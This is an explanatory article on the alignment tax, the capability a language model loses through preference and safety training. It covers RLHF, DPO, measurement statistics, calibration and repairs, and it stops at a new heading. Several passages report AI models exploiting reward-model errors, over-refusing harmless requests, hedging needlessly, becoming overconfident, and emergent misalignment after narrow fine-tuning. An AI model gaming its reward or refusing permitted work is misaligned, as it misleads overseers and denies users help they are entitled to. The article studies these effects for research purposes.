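# Reducing the alignment tax: second-stage fine-tuning, capability rewards and routing between specialised models

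## The alignment tax and the training that causes it

The alignment tax is the ability a language model loses when its developers train it to behave as people want. After such training, a model may follow instructions better and refuse dangerous requests but translate worse or make more mistakes when answering questions about a passage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax, and that a tax gives people a motive to use models that are more capable but less aligned.

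As arithmetic the idea is simple. Take a set of general tests, write Φ for a model's score on them, and subtract the score after training from the score before:

$$\text{tax} = \Phi(\text{model before}) - \Phi(\text{model after})$$

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the capability a model has lost relative to its pre-trained version. This definition includes losses from every later stage of training, even stages that had other purposes. For repairing the loss, a better baseline is the model just before its preference or safety training, because the comparison then isolates the effect of that training.

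### From raw model to assistant

Developers build a chat assistant in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. The model acquires most of its abilities at this stage, but it continues the text it is given, and the continuation is often not a reply. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's pre-trained model from 2020, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories.

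Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write good answers to sample prompts and the model trains to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used about 13,000 prompts here. They then had contractors rank between four and nine model answers to each prompt in a further set of 33,000, and used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The difference between two answers' numbers stands for the chance that a person would prefer one to the other:

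$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. The reward model learns whatever made the contractors choose as they did, and its score doesn't measure correctness separately.

The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model now counts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. It samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (Ouyang and colleagues used one called PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Training maximises this quantity:

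$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the training set *D*, *y* is an answer sampled from the policy π, and *r* is the reward model's score. The logarithm compares the answer's current probability with its probability in the starting model. Averaged over the policy's own answers, it equals the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for this movement. If an answer has become twice as probable, the logarithm is about 0.69, and a β of 0.1 subtracts about 0.07 from the reward. Ouyang and colleagues included this penalty to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

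The formula has no term for ability. The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but only on prompts in *D*. If *D* consists of requests for stories and advice, the policy can drift on translation without being penalised. A larger β is an imprecise correction, and when Ouyang and colleagues tried it, reward fell and the lost scores did not fully recover.

Later methods changed parts of this pipeline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops both the reward model and the sampling. It takes pairs of answers in which people preferred one, and adjusts the policy directly so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference:

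$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{pref}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{pref}} \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rej}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{rej}} \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here σ is the curve that turned score differences into chances above, and training makes the whole expression as small as possible. Only the gap between the two logarithms counts, so training can widen it by making the rejected answer less likely and leaving the preferred one unchanged. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, observed nearly this in a model with 4 billion parameters (weights), where at least 96% of the gap came from suppressing rejected answers. Yuan's version of DPO included an SFT term that anchors the preferred answers, which probably explains part of the imbalance.

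Verifiable rewards replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known result, or runs the tests that a piece of code must pass, and returns 1 or 0. The advantage is that a fluent but wrong answer scores 0, but most of what people ask an assistant for can't be checked this way.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often combine with verifiable rewards. PPO needs a second network to estimate how much reward a prompt should yield. In GRPO, the policy instead samples several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each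 correct answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. When all eight are correct, or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the prompt provides no training signal.

### Where the term comes from

The term "alignment tax" was in use before preference training was common. The entry for it on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much early discussion of AI risk, defines it broadly as the extra developer time, extra compute or reduced performance that comes with building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The performance loss can range from none, in which case nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to total. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, measured whether alignment interventions reduced language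 models' performance (a "tax") or improved it (a "bonus"). The interventions were mild, consisting of a prompt that described how a good assistant behaves and context distillation, which trains the model to behave without the prompt as it does with it.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the term "alignment tax" to RLHF. Human raters preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters, but RLHF caused regressions on public benchmarks. Scores fell below GPT-3's on SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Mixing pre-training text into the reinforcement learning reversed much of the decline. Because the baseline was GPT-3 itself, the figures do not show how much of the decline came from SFT and how much from reinforcement learning. The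 broad definition of the tax also includes compute, and alignment needed little of it. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3.

In the same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported nearly the opposite in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and averaged their accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, commonsense and text completion. Small models became less accurate after RLHF, a loss the paper calls a severe alignment tax. The two largest, at 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved on prompts without worked examples (zero-shot) and stayed level on prompts with them (few-shot). Models that had first trained on Python code also got better at programming after RLHF. Bai and colleagues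 gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises capability in large models, and warned that work on small models alone could mislead.

Bai and colleagues offered one likely explanation, that larger models are much less prone to forget old skills when they learn new ones. They also cautioned that nearly all the preference data came from 52-billion-parameter models, so both the data and the reward model were a poor fit for small models, which weakens the comparison across sizes. The layout of the multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The two 2022 papers contradict each other less than they seem to, because HellaSwag is the only benchmark they share. Bai and colleagues did not test translation, SQuAD or DROP, where InstructGPT's performance fell.

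If a few examples in the prompt are enough to bring the raw model level with the trained one, then RLHF mostly taught the large models to recognise what kind of answer was expected, and added little to what they knew. Bai and colleagues compared their models with raw pre-trained ones, but developers today often apply preference training to a model that already follows instructions well, which has already made that gain and can't make it again.

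*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the results of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, on the helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The model's alignment score rose from 61.64 to 65.40, but its average over five general benchmarks fell from 76.86 to 71.51.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After, all data | After, random selection of the data |
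|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic knowledge, multiple choice | 68.78 | 66.22 | 68.22 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science, multiple choice | 83.62 | 81.57 | 83.11 |
| HumanEval | short Python programs | 66.46 | 62.80 | 59.15 |
| GSM8K | school arithmetic in words | 84.91 | 76.27 | 83.17 |
| IFEval | obeying checkable instructions | 80.55 | 70.68 | 80.20 |
| Average | | 76.86 | 71.51 | 74.77 |

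At 8 billion parameters, the model is smaller than the two sizes that gained in 2022, so the finding about size could still hold. The model's starting point seems at least as good an explanation. The preferred answers in HH-RLHF came from 2022 models, and a model that already writes better answers could get worse by learning to imitate them. Training on a random subset of the data kept 3.16 of the 3.76 points of alignment gain and reduced general ability by 2.09 points, compared with 5.35 for the full set, though programming ability fell further.

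### How an ability goes missing

In that table, multiple-choice knowledge dropped by 2 to 3 points, arithmetic by almost 9 and instruction-following by almost 10. A single cause acting evenly is unlikely to explain such unequal losses, and a score can fall for several reasons.

The most obvious cause of the alignment tax is forgetting. A model's skills share the same weights, so an update that makes a polite answer more likely also changes weights that translation or arithmetic depend on. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) treats the tax as the forgetting of pre-trained abilities and reports a pronounced tax on language tasks in OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. In its experiments, techniques that reduced forgetting also tended to reduce the benefit of RLHF, a pattern that recurs across the field.

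An ability can also decline because the reward favours something else. Raters cannot check everything, and they like answers that are polite, thorough and careful. OpenAI instructed its labellers to reward epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. The model answered a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed by saying that nobody could accurately predict it. Bai and colleagues found that many of their early policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure, which they attributed to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Declining is easy to learn because the model only has to recognise a sensitive request, whereas a helpful answer has to be good in some particular way. Increasing the share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the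 problem.

More training on an imperfect reward makes this worse. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one reward model and also scored it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the policy scored higher on the model it was optimised against, so part of its apparent progress came from exploiting that model's errors.

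In other cases the model keeps the skill but scores lower on the test. It may refuse a harmless request (over-refusal) or give the right answer in the wrong form. Bai and colleagues noted that RLHF narrows the range of a model's outputs, which may make every answer a rigid test accepts improbable. In one of Yuan's tasks, the model had to extract a company's ticker, a section and a date from text in the style of a financial filing. Partway through DPO, accuracy under exact matching appeared to collapse to 61.6% because the model had begun writing "1" for "Item 1". When Yuan's scoring program accepted either form, accuracy was 98.8%.

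The same training run lowered the model's scores on three other tasks, by about half a point on extraction, 3.5 points on a task that required structured tool calls, and 30 points on a task that required assigning each query one of five labels. Most of the preference pairs taught the model to prefer long analytical prose, and the labelling task required the shortest output of the three. Yuan suggests that this mismatch in format determines which tasks get worse, but does not claim to have shown this, and results from three tasks and one small model could not show it.

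Hidden and forgotten abilities need different repairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "alignment tax" only for hidden abilities and treats forgetting as a separate problem, though most of the literature does not use the term this way. It gives a sound rule of thumb for telling the two apart. If a few examples in the prompt or a more careful instruction restore the skill, the weights still hold it. Some evidence suggests that safety training often leaves abilities in place. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reviews the hypothesis that post-training changes refusals and style more readily than knowledge and reasoning, and cites studies that found localised components for refusal in particular model families. It adds that these findings do not show that reasoning is untouched.

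### Is the tax inevitable?

Part of the disagreement over whether safety training must reduce general performance comes from definitions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice of general performance that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" bring. Among other work, it cites a study of a reasoning model in which greater safety went with a larger loss of ability. *EvalSafetyGap* argues against assuming that the loss is inevitable, because the studies behind the claim measure different aspects of the trade-off. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together.

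People also disagree about how large a loss must be to count as an alignment tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether alignment-related text in the pre-training data makes models better behaved. It did, but average benchmark scores fell by 2 to 4 points, which the paper calls minimal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a 2 to 5% loss on MMLU as the usual threshold at which a developer should stop reinforcement learning. MMLU scores held roughly steady in the pre-training experiment, so the two judgements do not quite conflict, but a team whose product depends on reasoning tests might not consider a 4-point loss minimal.

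The boldest position is that the tax can be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post, offers RLHF as an early example and quotes Bai and colleagues for support. RLHF made models converse naturally. Every leading laboratory adopted it, regardless of its views on catastrophic risk, because none could compete without it. The post argues that researchers should look for safety techniques of this kind, if they are possible, because even developers indifferent to safety would adopt them.

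Critics of the post replied that it had picked the wrong comparison. In practice, laboratories use RLHF to reward both usefulness and harmlessness, and the gain may come entirely from rewarding usefulness. If raters ignored harmlessness, the model would probably lose no ability. Users might even find it more capable, given how often they complain about refusals. Some safety measures also slow the system down every time it runs. An agent that considers the ethical consequences of each action as well as its likely success will take a little longer than one that considers only success.

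Bai and colleagues' own data partly support the critics. Their reward models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which answer was less harmful, and the reverse was also true, so the two aims do conflict. The conflict shrank as the reward models got larger, and a large model trained on both kinds of data could be both very helpful and much less harmful.

The critics have the stronger case that safe behaviour always involves some loss of capability. A model that declines a request can't fulfil it for that user, though the developer intends this loss when the request is dangerous. The post is also right that an assistant can be more useful after all its alignment training than the raw model was before it. Neither point can be used to predict whether a given round of preference training will damage a model's arithmetic, because that varies with the model, the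 data and the task, as Yuan's three results from a single run show.

### Where a developer can intervene

Forgetting results from changes to a model's weights, so a developer can reduce it by averaging the weights from before and after training or by limiting how far training moves them. Both methods require few extra resources, but neither corrects a reward that favours caution, and averaging only weakens the caution the model has learned from it.

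After reinforcement learning, further SFT on well-chosen answers can also restore a skill or output format that the reward had suppressed. But this extra stage can in turn weaken the model's alignment.

When the training objective causes the alignment tax, changing the reward addresses the cause. A developer can add a term for capability, such as a verifiable reward on maths and code, so that the policy no longer earns more reward for answers that are more appealing but less correct. The policy will optimise the new term as hard as it optimised the old one, so it will also exploit any flaws in the new term.

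All of these methods train a single policy to serve every aim. A developer can also train several policies, such as one for mathematics and one for safety, and then either distil them into a single model or use a router to choose which one handles each prompt. The developer then has to handle the conflict between the aims during distillation or routing instead of during the initial training.

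## Measuring what was lost

Before reducing an alignment tax, a developer has to find out how far each ability fell and why, by running the same tests on the model before and after preference training. Most mistakes happen when something other than the training also changes between the two runs.

### The baseline and the tests

The loss should be measured against the checkpoint (the saved weights at one point in training) from just before preference training began. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* did this with OpenLLaMA-3B, first training it to follow instructions and saving the result, then running preference training and measuring the drop from the saved model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise define the tax as a drop from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. A competitor's model is an even worse baseline than the raw pre-trained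 model, since it differs in data, size and much else.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety tax, the alignment tax of safety training on a reasoning model, as the fall in the model's reasoning score since just before that training, or zero if the score rose. When averaging over many benchmarks, it's safer to record a rise as a negative tax, because setting it to zero ignores chance rises while still counting chance falls. If training changed nothing and each measured difference had a random error of 2.5 points, the tax as *SAVeR²* defines it would still average about 1 point.

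The benchmarks should cover abilities that the training did not target. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, translation and reading comprehension fell steadily as the reward rose, but common-sense scores rose first and fell later. A developer who tested only common sense on an early checkpoint would have seen an improvement and missed the losses. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) used three benchmarks in which GPT-4 judges answer quality, and added Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks, to check for an alignment tax.

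Whether the training data covers an ability doesn't determine whether the model keeps it. In Yuan's experiment, performance fell on the tool-call task even though the preference pairs included tool calls, while extraction, which had no pairs, lost almost nothing. A good test set therefore includes tasks both similar to and different from the training data, including some whose answers look quite unlike the preferred ones.

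The prompt, the sampling settings, the token limit and the program that reads the answers should be the same for every model compared. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks, with the same sampling settings throughout and a cap of 32,000 tokens for all but two models. A tight cap can look like an alignment tax, because a model that has learned to write at length may run out of tokens before it reaches its answer. Numerical precision can also affect the results. Yuan trained on a base model compressed to 4 bits, and the gap between preferred and rejected answers was about 2.4 times as large on that base as on the uncompressed one.

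### Plotting ability against alignment

A developer can remove any alignment tax by discarding the preference training, so ability scores alone can't show that a repair works. Each checkpoint also needs an alignment score, so that it can be plotted with alignment on one axis and ability on the other. The points that no other point beats on both axes form the Pareto front. Methods that reduce forgetting tend to reduce the reward too, but benchmark scores alone would make each of them look successful.

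On the ability axis, a convenient summary is the share of the loss that the repair wins back:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{taxed}}{\text{original} - \text{taxed}}$$

A model that scored 80 before preference training, 72 after it and 78 after the repair has recovered 6 of 8 points, or 0.75. The share exceeds 1 if the repaired model beats the original, and it is negative if the repair did further damage. (For a model distilled from several specialists, a related score uses the specialists as the reference.)

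In the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct results from the previous section, the average was 76.86 for the original model and 71.51 for the taxed one. Training on a random subset of the preference data left it at 74.77. Counted as a repair, this gives a recovered share of 0.61 while giving up 16% of the alignment gain. Moving along the straight line between the original and taxed models would have recovered only 16% of the loss for the same reduction in alignment gain.

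On HumanEval alone the share is −1, because the score fell from 66.46 to 62.80 with all the data and to 59.15 with the subset. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so those scores correspond to 109, 103 and 97 correct programs. Each drop is six problems, which is weak evidence that the subset harmed programming.

The share recovered is also unstable when the tax is small. If the model lost only 1 point, a 1-point error in the repaired score can change the share from 0 to 1. Developers should report the points lost and recovered alongside the share.

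### How much of a drop is noise

Any score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. For answers marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of the random error, as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share correct and *n* the number of questions. At 80% on 500 questions this is about 1.8 points. The difference between two independent scores of that kind has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval reaches almost 5 points either way. A tax of 2 or 3 points would disappear in it.

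The remedy costs nothing. If both checkpoints answer the same questions, the developer can compare them question by question, and the differences in difficulty between questions mostly cancel. With *L* questions lost (right before, wrong after) and *G* gained, the standard error of the drop is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{L+G}{n} - \left(\frac{L-G}{n}\right)^2}$$

If the model now fails 30 of the 500 questions it used to get right and passes 20 it used to get wrong, the drop is 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.4. That still isn't conclusive, since the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 4.8. If answers changed at the same rate, a developer would need about 2,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 2 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes such power calculations.

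The numbers of lost and gained questions are worth reporting separately because, as Harmon and colleagues point out, learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another if a user needed the forgotten one. On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are due to luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the *k* options, so a model with accuracy *p* guesses correctly on a share (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1) of all questions. For a model at 70% on four-option questions, that is 10%. If the model guesses afresh on the second test, it will get three quarters of those questions wrong. About 7.5% of all questions will then go from right to wrong by chance, and as many will go from wrong to right.

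Small tests need repeated sampling. Some competition-mathematics tests have only about thirty questions, and a score of 50% with one attempt at each has a standard error of about 9 points. Miller separates this error into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the model's answers. Repeated attempts reduce only the second part. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, averaging four attempts per question halves the variance, and even unlimited attempts would remove only two thirds of it.

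Making more attempts per question can help even more in a before-and-after comparison, because the error from the choice of questions largely cancels. If training barely changed the model's chance of success on each of those 30 questions, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 10.5 points with one attempt per question and 2.6 with sixteen.

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to get steadier scores. In his true-or-false example, a temperature of zero makes the model either always pass or always fail each question. The variance of a single run stays the same, and extra attempts can no longer reduce it.

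Two mistakes make results look more certain than they are. One is to count sixteen answers to the same question as sixteen questions instead of averaging them first. The other is to treat related questions as independent. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and in Miller's data, accounting for this tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which at 50% means the true standard error is double the reported one.

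Testing five repairs on five benchmarks makes 25 comparisons, and one or two of them will look significant at the 5% level even if no repair has any effect. *evalci* corrects for all the comparisons, including those a team might leave out of its report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation to several models at once.

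"No significant difference" also doesn't mean "no tax", because a small enough test will never find one. A developer who wants to claim that an ability survived should use an equivalence test, which means setting a tolerable loss in advance and checking that the whole 90% interval lies within it. In the example with 30 lost and 20 gained, the 90% interval runs from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 0.3, so the model passes at a tolerance of 5 points and fails at 3. Yuan set the tolerance at 5 points. Extraction passed, but tool calls failed because one of their two intervals reached a loss of 5.3 points, even though the average loss was only 3.5.

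None of these formulas accounts for randomness in training. Yuan repeated the same run with eight random seeds, and final accuracy on the labelling task ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%. The standard error from the 160 test questions is under 4 points. A team that trains one taxed model and one repaired model could easily mistake a lucky seed for a good method.

### Finding out why a score fell

Once a drop is clearly real, the developer can check how the model responds to the questions it no longer gets right. Refusals are the easiest to count. If the model refuses 20 of 500 questions, the developer can compare the two checkpoints fairly only on the other 480, since the refused questions may have been unusually hard or easy.

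The developer should next use a lenient parser, which accepts the right answer in any form. The developer should write the parser's rules before seeing the results and apply them to every checkpoint. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code reasoning answered with a number where the test wanted a letter, or put the answer inside Python code. The amount of forgetting they measured in these models depended heavily on how they extracted the answers.

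The same test can also confirm a real loss. On Yuan's labelling task, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. At the end of training, 10.6% of the outputs were not valid labels, and counting all of them as correct would have raised accuracy to only 74%. Many of the invalid outputs during the run were made-up labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Invalid labels peaked at 19.6% midway through training and then declined, which raised overall accuracy slightly, while valid but wrong labels kept increasing.

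Shorter answers can also reduce accuracy, because many models solve problems by writing out the steps. The developer should record answer lengths and repeat the test, explicitly asking the model to show its working. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) took versions of the open 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 that normally reason before answering, and made them answer directly without changing their weights. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval.

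To separate a lost skill from an unreliable one, the developer samples many answers per question and asks how often at least one is right. With *n* samples of which *c* are correct, the chance that a random group of *k* contains a correct one is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If a model answers a question correctly in four of sixteen attempts, its estimated chance of getting at least one correct answer is 25% with one attempt and 73% with four. On GSM8K, the raw Olmo 3 model got 56% right at the first attempt and the fully trained reasoning version 93%, but Karouzos and colleagues found that with sixteen attempts all their models reached 94 to 97%. Measuring success over many attempts requires questions with open answers, because sixteen random guesses on a four-option question include the right one 99% of the time.

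The last check is to give both checkpoints a few worked examples in the prompt, because examples may help the original model too. Harmon and colleagues found that such examples reduced some of the apparent forgetting in models specialised for code.

| Result on the lost questions | Likely cause | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Many end in a refusal | Over-refusal | More harmless prompts in the training data, or a reward for helping with them |
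| A lenient parser restores the score | Changed format | Short SFT on correct answers in the required form |
| Asking for working restores it | Shorter answers | SFT on worked solutions, or a reward for correct final answers |
| One attempt is worse, sixteen are as good as before | Less reliable skill | Sampling answers, keeping the correct ones and training on them |
| One attempt is as good, sixteen are worse | Lost diversity | Weight averaging, or lighter preference training |
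| Examples in the prompt restore it | Hidden skill | A better prompt, or short SFT |
| Nothing restores it | Forgetting | Weight averaging, smaller weight changes, or retraining on the skill |

Real drops usually mix several of these causes, so it helps to count how many lost questions fall under each before choosing a repair.

### Calibration and diversity

Some losses leave accuracy untouched. A model is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts answers into *M* bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin *B* by its size:

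$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measured the alignment tax by comparing base models with their released instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | Accuracy, raw (%) | Accuracy, tuned (%) | ECE, raw | ECE, tuned |
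|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by less than 3 points in each case, but the models became much too confident. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. These figures cover everything the developers did after pre-training, so they don't isolate the effect of preference training.

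*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods. SFT produced good calibration, while reinforcement learning and DPO made it worse. For two of the tasks, the rejected answers in DPO were empty strings, so those results may not apply to ordinary preference data.

Training on verifiable rewards does not fix poor calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that it raises confidence and worsens overconfidence in mathematics. Whether fine-tuning harms or improves calibration may depend on the kind of question, however. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that instruction tuning harmed calibration on multiple-choice questions but, by some measures, improved it on open ones.

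Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports for nine recent model releases and found that none included them, although OpenAI had done so for GPT-4. They also warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins, and that a model can score near zero by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. AUROC can detect this second problem because it measures the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. If ECE has worsened but AUROC has not, the model still ranks its answers as well as before, and rescaling its confidence may be enough to restore calibration.

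Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues sampled sixteen answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart their meanings were at each stage of training. In the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, SFT removed 38% of the raw model's diversity, DPO another 23% and reinforcement learning 5%. In the reasoning version, SFT removed 62% and DPO only 4%, while reinforcement learning restored 4%. DPO therefore removed 37% of the diversity left after SFT in the first model and about 11% in the second. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) used a different measure and found that diversity fell at every stage in the older OLMo-2-7B.

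Some of that loss of diversity is welcome because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On IFEval, 83% of the drop remained, so the model had narrowed its range of good answers. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, only 38% remained. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred both final models to the raw one in over 97% of comparisons, but their stories were 63% less diverse. Scoring one story at a time would show the improvement but not the lost diversity.

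## Simple repairs to try first

When the tests point to forgetting, a developer can try five simple repairs before changing the reward or training more models. Those more demanding methods are worth using only if they work better than the simple repairs. Three of the repairs limit how far preference training moves the model: stopping earlier, raising the KL penalty, and training only small adapters. The fourth mixes earlier training data into the new training, and the fifth averages the model's weights with its weights from before preference training.

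*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compared all of these on OpenLLaMA-3B. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and then used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data to make it more helpful and harmless. In each of ten rounds of preference training, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and trained on the answer that a reward model scored highest. The benchmarks were four sets of common-sense and school questions, two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. Every repair also lowered the reward, so the repairs should be compared by how much ability each one keeps at a given reward.

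### Moving the model less

With early stopping, the developer saves checkpoints during preference training, tests each for alignment and ability, and keeps the one with the best balance of the two. In the OpenLLaMA-3B experiment, earlier checkpoints had lost less ability in translation and reading comprehension but had gained less reward.

Stopping early works best when the damage appears late in training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this pattern in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. In open models, the misbehaviour typically appeared after the model had learned 75 to 100% of the task, so using an earlier checkpoint could avoid most of it with little loss of task performance. For GPT-4o, the researchers had no intermediate checkpoints and lowered the learning rate instead, which avoided 76.5% of the misalignment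 and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Models may lose abilities at a different stage of training, which developers can check by saving checkpoints often.

Developers can raise the KL penalty by increasing its coefficient, β. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* tested values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with PPO. Larger values preserved more ability, though weight averaging offered a much better trade-off. Below 0.05, training collapsed before the reward reached its peak. The warning signs were shorter answers, unfinished sentences, sudden refusals and a sharp fall in reward. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, got their best human ratings with β at 0.01 to 0.02. Reward models score on different scales, so a developer can't simply copy a coefficient from another training run.

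Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, saw a similar trade-off in DPO. A higher β (a stronger penalty) raised average benchmark scores but lowered scores on two tests of chat quality. A very weak penalty hurt both. With β at 0.001, Qwen1.5-7B's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, fell from 6.97 before preference training to 6.25.

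*RL's Razor* (2025) provides good evidence that the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its starting point, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets, whatever the training method. A developer can therefore use this divergence as an early warning of forgetting, without running the old benchmarks at every checkpoint.

Raising the penalty may still be a poor way to keep the shift small. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting to on-policy data (answers sampled from the model in training) rather than the KL penalty. SFT also caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at every epoch (a full pass through the data), but answers sampled only once, from the starting model, were not enough. These results would make sense if on-policy training teaches the same skill with a smaller shift, while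 a stronger penalty reduces the shift partly by preventing the model from learning.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the change in another way. It freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, *B* is 4,096 by *r* and *A* is *r* by 4,096, where *r* is the rank. At rank 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*.

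The rank and position of the adapters both matter. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In the OpenLLaMA-3B experiment, adapters on both blocks aligned the model well at rank 16, while adapters on the feed-forward blocks alone needed rank 512. At rank 512, an adapter for the matrix *W* above has a quarter as many trainable numbers as *W* itself. If an adapter is too small, the model will forget little only because it has learned little from the fine-tuning.

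### Replaying earlier data

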